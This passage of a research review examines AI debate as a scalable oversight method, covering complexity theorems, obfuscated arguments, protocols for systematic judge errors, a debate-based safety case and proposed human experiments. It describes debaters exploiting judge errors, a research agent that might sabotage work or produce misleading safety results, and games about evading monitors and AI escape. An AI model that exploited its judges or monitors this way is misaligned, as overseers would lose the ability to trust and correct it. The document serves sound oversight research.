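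We can't use model judges to predict how accurate people would be. GPT-4o came within a point of people's average accuracy in Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, but it was 27 points more accurate than people in Carro and colleagues' debates. Instructing a model to hold a belief is also no substitute for a belief that a person already has. Confidence was related to accuracy differently in people and models. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same sample, but copies of Claude that had been told to hold a misconception were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

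Findings about juries are equally hard to transfer, because measuring how often people make the same mistake about the same argument requires human verdicts.

If developers use a model as the judge in training, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did in 2026, results with that model are direct evidence about the training and don't have to transfer to people. The developers would still need human judgements to check whether the model rewards the answers people would want it to.

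## What can mathematical results about debate settle?

A theorem about optimal play can cover every possible dishonest debater, including AI systems that nobody has built yet, whereas an experiment tests debate only against the dishonest debaters who took part. Theorists have proved that an honest debater can always win in mathematical models of debate, often with a reasonable amount of computation and with the judge checking very little. But these proofs assume that the judge answers small questions well enough and that training finds the winning strategies, and only experiments can show whether those assumptions hold.

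In the notation used earlier, the theorems have roughly this form:

$$A\big(J,(D^{*},D),Q,P\big)=1\quad\text{for every dishonest debater } D.$$

Here $D^{*}$ is an honest strategy that the theorists describe, and $J$ is any judge who meets their assumptions.

### Questions too hard for the judge

The first theorem appeared in the 2018 proposal for debate. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the algorithm can answer only the questions in the class P. If one debater suggests a solution that the algorithm can check, such as a completed sudoku, it can handle the larger class NP. Each further reply lets it handle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle everything in PSPACE, which contains the questions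 a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below $2^{1000}$ and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, so Bob points to that half, and Alice has to halve it again and give a count for its lower half. After 1,000 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some subtraction and test one number, even though the original range is far too large to search.

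However, Bob has to know which half Alice is lying about. The best method known in 2018 for counting the primes would take around $2^{500}$ steps, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't affect the proof, because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called their results "analogies only" and did not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

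### An honest strategy that debaters can afford

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many. It also brings people back into the model to answer small questions.

For example, suppose a carmaker has 10,000 letters from customers and wants to know how many report a brake fault. A person could find out by reading all of them. In a debate, Alice predicts what that person would decide about each letter and adds up the results. Bob then points to one prediction or one step of the addition that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that, so the judge reads at most one letter. If Alice has been honest, none of Bob's challenges will succeed. If she has lied, at least one step must be wrong, and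 Bob can find it by doing the same work as Alice.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, and the 2018 method for checking long simulations worked only if every step had a fixed result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed a version for judges who give each answer with some probability. It requires that small changes in those probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. They formalised this protocol in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so any doubts should be about the assumptions rather than the mathematics.

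One assumption is that the honest debater can carry out the whole procedure. An AI system may be right for reasons it can't break down into a practical number of small human judgements, and the theorem doesn't cover such cases.

The theorem also guarantees only the answer that the person would have reached by reading every letter. If that person always mistakes complaints about tyres for complaints about brakes, a perfectly played debate will reproduce the mistake. This dependence on people remains even without an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops similar protocols with a single AI system, and these also rely on an outside source for the small answers.

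### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Doubly-efficient debate doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which stopped the OpenAI physics debates. A debater still has to guess which part of the opponent's argument to attack.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each part is true. Alice must then choose a part where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

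Suppose Alice's argument has 100 parts and exactly one is false. Bob can say that each part is 99% likely to be true. Alice would have to know which part is false to beat him, but she hid the flaw so well that she can't find it either. So Bob no longer has to solve a harder problem than Alice does.

This has a cost. If the conclusion needs all 100 parts to be true, it is certainly false. But someone who treated Bob's estimates as independent would give it a probability of

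$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%.$$

Small errors in the estimates have added up to a large error in the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires stability, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of the parts must not change the conclusion much. A conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can be stable, but one that rests on a long chain of essential steps usually isn't. The theorem guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent, but only for arguments that meet such conditions.

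In comments on the requirements, Irving also stresses that Alice must know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. Without this condition, he says, people could rewrite problems in a mathematical form that always seems to offer plenty of independent evidence.

Independence may be hard to find in practice. Ten experiments that use the same faulty dataset are much weaker evidence than ten unrelated ones, and someone has to notice that they share it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that debate may fail on some research questions because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

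We don't know how many real arguments are stable. Irving thinks that most experiments since the original proposal have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so the lack of reports about them is not reassuring. He would like more experiments with people and more datasets designed to produce such arguments.

### How much the judge has to check

Because human judges have limited time, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity (DQC) as the fewest bits of a debate a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict. A bit is a single yes-or-no piece of information.

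Their method is a form of cross-examination. Imagine the problem as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number, then looks at that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with $s$ gates, this takes at most

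$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits. A circuit with a million gates needs about 23 bits, and one with a trillion gates needs about 43. Nearly all of those bits are just the number of the gate, and the judge checks only one step of the reasoning.

The same idea works for any debate whose judge follows an efficient procedure. Alice writes out the judge's own calculation and Bob points to a mistake in it. This allowed Brown-Cohen and colleagues to prove that

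$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly}=\{f: DQC(f)\le O(\log n)\},$$

where $n$ is the length of the input and "poly" means that the judge may also receive a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length. In other words, if debate can settle a problem efficiently at all, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

The paper gives a figure of about 20 checks for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. But that is the minimum for problems in which every bit of the input can matter, and harder problems can need a multiple of that. Letting the judge check at random could lower the minimum by only about three checks.

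These results make human time look like a small obstacle, but they again assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows fixed rules without error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited computing power, when they can't inspect how the judge works, or when the questions are about human values. They also don't know whether debates between real language models would need as few checks.

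When a verdict depends on one check, a mistake in that check decides the debate. A dishonest Alice can put her lie in a step that the judge will wrongly accept, so Bob's correct challenge fails. A dishonest Bob can challenge a correct step that the judge will wrongly reject.

### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving tries to weaken the assumption of a perfect judge. He starts from a procedure that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or only random ones. He then assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

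His solution lets Bob, who argues that Alice's claim is false, overrule some of the human answers. Before the debate, Bob fixes a rule for which answers he will reject, and the rule can cover at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. He can replace those answers with anything he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that holds no matter which answers are wrong, up to that fraction.

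Suppose Alice claims that at least 500 of the carmaker's 10,000 letters report a brake fault. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, Bob can overrule the judge on 100 letters:

| True number of reports | Number the judge would count | Verdict without Bob's rule | Verdict with Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 550 | Alice wins, wrongly | Alice loses, rightly |
| 650 | 650 | Alice wins, rightly | Alice wins, rightly |
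| 550 | 550 | Alice wins, rightly | Alice loses, wrongly |

The protection also causes some true claims to be rejected. If Alice had claimed that at least one letter reported a fatal crash, a handful of genuine reports wouldn't be enough for the claim to be accepted, because Bob could overrule all of them.

Bob can't write down in advance what he would do with every possible question. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of him, called Cliff. Whenever a human answer comes up, the debaters ask Cliff whether to reject it, and then reset him so that he can't adapt to the debate. The developers can check that Cliff isn't rejecting too much by trying him on random questions. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, he should reject about ten or fewer answers out of 1,000. But Cliff has to work out a good rule before he knows where the debate will go.

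It also matters which questions the 1% refers to. If it means 1% of the questions people normally encounter, Bob can probably reject every answer relevant to a given debate, since those answers are a tiny part of the total. Alice would then lose even when she is right. If it means 1% of the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, Bob can reject far fewer answers. But those questions may be very strange, and we have little reason to believe that people get 99% of them right.

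A commenter raised a version of the first problem. Suppose people could judge whether a computer program will eventually stop, but were wrong about a small fraction of all programs. A debate about one program would involve only a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could overrule people's answers about every one of them.

The same discussion covered the problem of measuring $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no answer key. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Another was for developers to raise $\varepsilon$ until the AI system stopped making progress on the intended task, then lower it slightly. This would give them about as much protection as they could have while the system still made progress, but they wouldn't know whether it was enough.

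### Whether training finds the honest strategy

Even with a suitable judge, a theorem shows only that a winning honest strategy exists. Irving and colleagues hoped in 2018 that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, would come close to an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy, and that training would be stable there. Without that stability, debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against lies, and lose to the next dishonest strategy.

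Self-play produced superhuman players of Go and chess, but the rules of those games determine the winner without error. Model judges make errors, and critics in debate training learned to exploit them. Guan and Hou's disappointing results with prover–estimator debate suggest that a protocol supported by a theorem can also have trouble in training.

When a judge makes exploitable errors, optimal play includes exploiting them, so training debaters better doesn't always help. An experiment with weak debaters might not reveal these errors.

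### Human judgement in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, shows how the theory might fit into one. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The argument makes four claims:

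1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will stay honest while in use, because its training continues.
4. The company uses the agent in a setting that can tolerate some errors.

In a summary of the paper, Hilton and colleagues (2025) write that, besides debate, the training needs guarantees that the agent explores enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and "good human input". Together, these are supposed to solve outer alignment, the problem of making sure training rewards the behaviour people want.

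Evidence about people bears mainly on the second claim. If judges reward honest arguments, an agent that wins debates should have learned to be honest. If judges make systematic errors, the agent may have learned to exploit them, and the first claim becomes a reason for concern because the agent would be good at doing so. More training wouldn't help, since the same kind of judge would keep rewarding the same behaviour.

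The remaining errors, which the fourth claim is meant to cover, are easier to tolerate when they are scattered. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 research tasks and gets 20 wrong. If the mistakes are spread over unrelated projects, later work will probably expose many of them. But if the 20 tasks it got wrong are the 20 tests of whether the company's next model is safe, the company may release a dangerous model even though 98% of the agent's work was correct.

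This kind of concentration is plausible because people like to believe that a new safety method works. Bowkis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the safety case, argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending sabotage. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. The safety case needs good human input on these tasks.

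### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about controlling superintelligent AI, debated scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began the 90-minute session at the ILIAD III conference by looking for their largest disagreements. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, signalled that he strongly disagreed.

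In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said the right time to slow down AI development was "now".

Both men had already written about human judges. In a list of reasons to expect alignment to fail, Yudkowsky argued that human raters make predictable errors, so a system that learned perfectly how to earn high ratings would learn to exploit those errors.

One objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that neural networks cope surprisingly well with bad data. A network can learn to read handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label remains the most common for each digit. This works because random errors are spread across the wrong labels. If the people labelling the digits always mistook a certain style of 7 for a 1, the network would learn the same mistake. The result is reassuring about careless judges but provides little evidence about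 biased ones, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument.

In his published work, Irving accepts that people make systematic errors and tries to limit the damage. The protocol with Cliff requires that there not be too many errors, but it doesn't require anyone to know where they are. This answers the claim that any predictable human error is fatal, because an argument with enough independent support can hold despite some errors.

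A pessimist can reply, as Irving acknowledges, that trained debaters will lead judges to questions where errors are common. His best response is that developers can identify these questions by watching the debaters, and could then have expert teams study a sample at length to find out how often ordinary judges go wrong. This would reveal mistakes that people correct when they have more time and expertise, but not mistakes that the experts share. Neither theory nor experiment has yet shown how common those shared mistakes would be in debates between systems more capable than any expert.

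## Which experiments could narrow the remaining gap?

Researchers could close much of the gap with experiments that are possible today. The most direct experiment would have people and AI systems debate the same questions in front of the same judges. Others would test progressively stronger debaters, train debaters on human verdicts, or use questions whose answers only experts can check. None of these experiments can cover debaters stronger than today's, or questions that even experts get wrong.

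### People and AI systems debating the same questions

When Michael and colleagues replaced human debaters with GPT-4, debate's lead over consultancy disappeared, but the timing and the small sample make this result hard to interpret. A larger experiment with a crossed design would avoid both problems. Researchers would run both debate and consultancy, each with human and with AI debaters, in the same period. They would use every question in all four conditions and assign judges at random.

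This design measures the effect of replacing human debaters with AI systems. The human-only finding transfers to those systems if debate's lead is about the same size with AI debaters as with people, but not if the lead shrinks or reverses. Either result would be weak evidence about later models or debaters trained to win.

Both groups of debaters would need the same word limits and the same delay before each message. Otherwise the experiment would partly measure speed and volume, which explained most of the AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments.

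Researchers could also have people debate against AI systems. Suppose judge accuracy falls by 12 points when an AI replaces the human liar, but rises by only 5 when an AI replaces the human defending the truth. If the two effects are additive, human-only experiments would overstate accuracy in debates between AI systems by 7 points, because using AI helps the liar more than the honest debater.

### How many verdicts a crossed design needs

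The difficulty is that a change in debate's lead is much harder to detect than the lead itself. Suppose judges are right about 80% of the time in each condition and give $n$ verdicts in each. The standard error of each accuracy, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{n}}=\frac{0.4}{\sqrt n}.$$

Let $H$ be debate's lead over consultancy with human debaters and $M$ its lead with AI debaters. The average lead, $(H+M)/2$, is a main effect. The change in the lead, $H-M$, is an interaction, and it shows whether the finding transfers. Both combine the same four accuracies, but only the average is divided by two, so its standard error is $0.4/\sqrt n$, half the change's standard error of $0.8/\sqrt n$.

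For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The sample for an average lead of ten points is then

$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\times0.4}{0.10}\right)^2\approx125$$

verdicts per condition. Doubling the standard error quadruples the sample:

| Effect to detect | Verdicts per condition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| An average lead of 10 points | 125 | About 500 |
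| A lead that shrinks by 10 points | 502 | About 2,000 |
| A lead that shrinks by 5 points | 2,007 | About 8,000 |

Michael and colleagues had 413 sessions across their four conditions. For their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants to detect an interaction between protocol and prior beliefs, assuming a conventional medium effect size. In the crossed design, an interaction of that size would change debate's lead by 40 points, so an experiment planned on that assumption would probably miss the loss of a ten-point lead.

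The totals in the table also assume that verdicts are independent and that the effect is the same for every question. Suppose instead that the change in debate's lead varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. With Khan and colleagues' 47 questions, this variation alone would produce a standard error of

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{47}}\approx4.4\text{ points}.$$

That is more than the 3.6 points allowed for detecting a ten-point change, so adding judges could not make up for having so few questions. With 400 questions, the variation would contribute only 1.5 points. Researchers should therefore collect a few verdicts on each of several hundred questions. Having several judges read the same transcript would save the debaters' time, but their verdicts would tend to agree, so they would add less information than verdicts on separate debates.

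Finding no significant change would not show that the result transfers. Even if the measured lead were exactly the same for people and AI in the experiment with 2,000 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to 7 points. The researchers could rule out the loss of an entire ten-point lead, but not the loss of half of it.

### Scoring how far a protocol favours the truth

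A crossed design also needs a fair way to score the protocols. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues against scoring them by judge accuracy. It describes a hypothetical protocol in which an AI picks any answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been just as accurate without supervising anything.

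They propose the agent score difference, which compares the rewards that an AI gets for arguing for the true answer and for the false one:

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_T-\log p_F.$$

Here $p_T$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and $p_F$ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the AI argues for that instead. If $p_T$ is 0.8 and $p_F$ is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything the AI argues, the AI gets the same reward for a lie as for the truth, so the score is zero.

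For a training method, the reward for honesty matters more than the judge's accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, honest consultants won about 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, a difference of 48 percentage points. In debate, the honest side won 84% and the dishonest side 16%, a difference of 68 points. Consultancy would be more accurate than debate if nearly all the consultants were honest, but a consultant would still gain only 48 points by telling the truth.

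Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their score, which measures how well a protocol rewards truth, on 100 mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and some of the stronger models arguing before it had a calculator. Debate scored highest. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because the consultant could mislead the judge more easily in conversation. This was a small demonstration with one model judge, and the models lied because they were instructed to. The score also depends on which models do the lying, and could be lower with a model that lies better.

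### Ever stronger debaters

A second reason to doubt transfer is that AI debaters will keep improving. Researchers could keep the questions and human judges the same and have copies of each model debate each other, moving from weaker models to stronger ones. Steady or rising judge accuracy would support transfer to somewhat stronger systems. If accuracy started to fall with the best models, it would be a warning even if debate still beat consultancy.

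Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did something similar with model judges. They had models play four games in which an overseer faces an opponent that is usually more capable. In the debate game, the overseer is the judge. The other games are Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer; a game about finding malicious behaviour hidden in code; and a wargame in which a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

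They compared each model's rating in a game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ability made little difference. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, neither the judges' nor the debaters' ability mattered much. Human judges won't become more capable with each new model, so the result about debaters is more relevant to them. It is less encouraging than Khan and colleagues' finding that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but it doesn't suggest that stronger debaters make judges less accurate.

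Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance that oversight would succeed if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which supervised a stronger one still, and so on up to the target system. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities of success. They chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance for a target rated 400 points above the first overseer. With a gap that size, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

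| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. That rate is far higher than in the other games, but random players almost never win those.

These estimates depend heavily on extrapolation. Engels and colleagues assumed that the trends would continue in a straight line, although they expect performance in any game to level off eventually, as it did in a simple counting game once models had found the winning strategy. They also assumed that the steps were independent, but an error in one could carry over to the next.

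An invented example shows how badly a trend can mislead. Suppose that each new model gains 80 rating points at defending true answers and 50 at defending false ones. From the fifth model onwards, honest debaters stop improving because they already find all the best evidence, but dishonest debaters continue to improve. Judge accuracy follows from the honest side's rating lead:

| Model | Honest side's lead | Actual accuracy | Accuracy predicted from models 1 to 4 |
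|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 240 | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 140 | 69% | 85% |
| 8 | 40 | 56% | 89% |

Researchers who had tested only the first four models would have had no sign of the decline. Recording why accuracy changes could give some warning. In Engels and colleagues' coding game, stronger models won more often because more of their malicious code worked, not because they hid it better. If accuracy in a debate rises only because debaters find better quotations, it should stop rising once they have found all the relevant ones.

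### Debaters trained on human verdicts

Testing better models doesn't show what debaters learn from training on a judge's verdicts. To measure this, researchers could train a debater on the verdicts of one group of people and save copies of it at intervals. That group and a second one would then judge each copy's debates about new questions with known answers. This experiment would address the shift from ordinary debaters to trained ones and, to some extent, the shift in judges.

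If both groups of judges remain as accurate or become more accurate while the debaters become more persuasive, the results with untrained debaters probably carry over. If accuracy falls only among the judges who supplied the training verdicts, the debaters have learned those judges' habits, and a larger, more varied group of judges might help. A fall in both groups would be the most worrying result, because it would mean the debaters had found weaknesses that many people share.

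A short training run would be affordable on a research grant. One hundred training steps with 64 debates each would need 6,400 verdicts. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 per session in their experiment with detective stories, where a session lasted about 15 minutes and included one main debate. At that rate, the verdicts would cost about $29,000 before fees and bonuses. The Alignment Project, a funding programme of the UK's AI Security Institute, awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025.

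However, a short training run could end before the debaters learn their most effective tricks. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the small model judge's verdicts became much less accurate only after the first 50 training steps. Researchers could train debaters for longer by using a model that imitates human verdicts as the judge, and then show the resulting debates to people. They would learn which tricks also work on people, but would miss any human weakness that the model hadn't copied.

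### Errors that survive a good reply

Searching directly for a protocol's worst failures may find them sooner than training does. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments to exploit judges' biases, they left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the faulty logic.

Some evidence suggests that pointing out the manipulation would help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people who notice manipulation may be better judges anyway, and only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate identified the manipulated side.

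In a worst-case search, people and models would write as many misleading arguments as they could and keep the ones that fooled judges. The best honest debaters would then have plenty of time to reply, and new judges would decide. New judges are essential because some arguments will have fooled the first judges by luck. Suppose the searchers show each of 200 arguments to ten judges, and every argument has a 30% chance of fooling any one judge. About two of the arguments will fool seven or more of their ten judges, even though they are no more persuasive than the rest.

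One false argument that reliably wins against the best reply shows that a protocol can fail, probably with AI debaters too. Finding no such argument is weaker evidence. If a search produced 300 arguments and none survived a good reply, the true survival rate for arguments from that search would probably be below 1%. But even at 1%, a debater that could choose the best of 250 arguments would usually win, and training might find different kinds of arguments. The search also wouldn't show how often trained debaters would discover the failures it found.

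One experiment could start with cross-examination. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks cognitive scientists to test whether it helps against ambiguous arguments, as it seemed to in the OpenAI physics debates. This test would be easier to run with AI debaters because researchers can copy them exactly.

AISI also asks for trials of prover–estimator debate with people, and for tests of whether small changes to the inputs alter the outcome. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent steps, raising the judge's confidence in each step from 95% to 97% raises the conclusion's probability from 36% to 54%, which changes the verdict from "probably false" to "probably true". Experimenters could reword steps without changing their meaning and count how often the verdict changes.

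### Judges in working conditions

The people who judge debates for a living won't be in the same situation as participants in an experiment. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 position paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- biased judgement that depends on context
- values that differ between people
- limited attention and capacity for work
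- limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise
- too little expertise to check the answers

Debate experiments have mostly studied judges' bias and lack of expertise, but their limited attention would be easy to study too. Researchers could give the same debates to people in their first hour of judging and in their sixth, or to people who learn the right answers afterwards and people who never do. If a protocol keeps its lead under these conditions, laboratory results are a better guide to how it will work in practice than if tired judges start favouring the more confident debater. AISI asks the related question of whether spending more time on each judgement is worth having fewer judgements to train on.

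Another difference is how often the judge sees a false answer. AISI points out that people who check the work of AI agents may see almost nothing wrong, which makes it hard to stay attentive. A debate judge could face the same problem if one model proposes answers that are nearly always right and another criticises them, and might learn to ignore the critic. Researchers could test this by showing one group of judges false proposals in 50% of debates and another group in 2%, then comparing what share of the false proposals each group catches. Collecting 200 verdicts on false proposals in the 2% group would take 10,000 debates, which may be why laboratory experiments rarely use such low rates.

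These tests can't settle how to judge questions about contested values. Researchers can measure whether debate changes people's opinions about such questions or makes people agree more, but without an answer key they can't tell whether the new opinions are better.

### Questions that only experts can mark

The shift from questions with known answers to questions without them is the hardest to study. Researchers can partly study it with sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues tried in 2022. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, describe its three roles, with the model "sandwiched" between non-experts and experts. The model can do a task but may not do what people want. The non-experts, who couldn't do or check the task unaided, supervise the model using the method under test. The experts then mark the result.

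For debate, non-experts might judge arguments about medical questions. Suppose they are right 55% of the time alone and 70% after a debate, while experts are right 90% of the time. Debate has then closed

$$\frac{70-55}{90-55}\approx43\%$$

of the gap. It would count in favour of transfer if debate continued to close a similar share as the questions became harder. It would count against transfer if non-experts did no better than by accepting the model's own answer.

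Recchia and colleagues recommend both of these checks. Their reanalysis of earlier work suggested that people's own knowledge can also inflate the results, so a good sandwiching experiment needs questions on which the non-experts have little to add.

Some sandwiching experiments also use models in place of people. Zhou and colleagues had a system ask users simple questions about a website they wanted to build. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting plans met 55% of the users' requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. But models played most of the users and did most of the marking, so the result is weak evidence about human supervisors.

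Average accuracy can also hide the failures that matter most. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people answer 3,957 questions on subjects such as unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour by AI. They compared the majority answers of people with and without AI assistance:

| Assistance | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on questions the model got wrong |
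|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| The task divided into parts by Gemini, mostly with answers filled in | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so assistance may not have caused the whole difference. They also didn't test debate, where an opponent might point out the mistake. But two copies of one model may make the same mistake. Debate experiments should therefore report results separately for questions that the debaters' model gets wrong when it answers alone.

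### Errors that experts miss

Sandwiching fails when the experts are wrong too, and Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen in alignment research. For example, researchers may test a safety method on a small model deliberately trained to deceive, and then have to judge how far the result applies to a much more capable model. In most sciences, later work exposes such misjudgements. But a company that wrongly concludes its next AI system is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

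Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing supervision on tasks that experts can mark but other people can't, and on research completed after the model's training data ends. Completed research has an advantage when experts share an error. They mention that 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. In a sandwiching experiment on this question in 1880, the experts would have marked the wrong answer as right. Experiments and theory later settled the question.

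Debaters could argue about how a recent study turned out, without seeing its results, and the judge would then predict the outcome. The most informative studies would be those that surprised experts. If debate helped judges predict these surprises, that would be evidence that it can correct errors experts share. If it made judges more confident in what the experts expected, it would probably do the same on questions that nobody has settled. However, researchers can only use questions that someone eventually found a way to answer, and these may be easier to debate than those still unanswered.

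Judges would also have to combine evidence whose errors are related. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong rises to at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI agents on predictions about related events, whose outcomes would show whether the agents had accounted for those connections. Researchers could use the same events to test debate judges.

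They also propose an exercise in which one team uses an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. The organisers would know where the planted errors were, so they could count the ones the second team missed and see what those errors had in common. But mistakes that an AI makes unintentionally may differ from those it plants, and the organisers couldn't count errors that neither team knew about.
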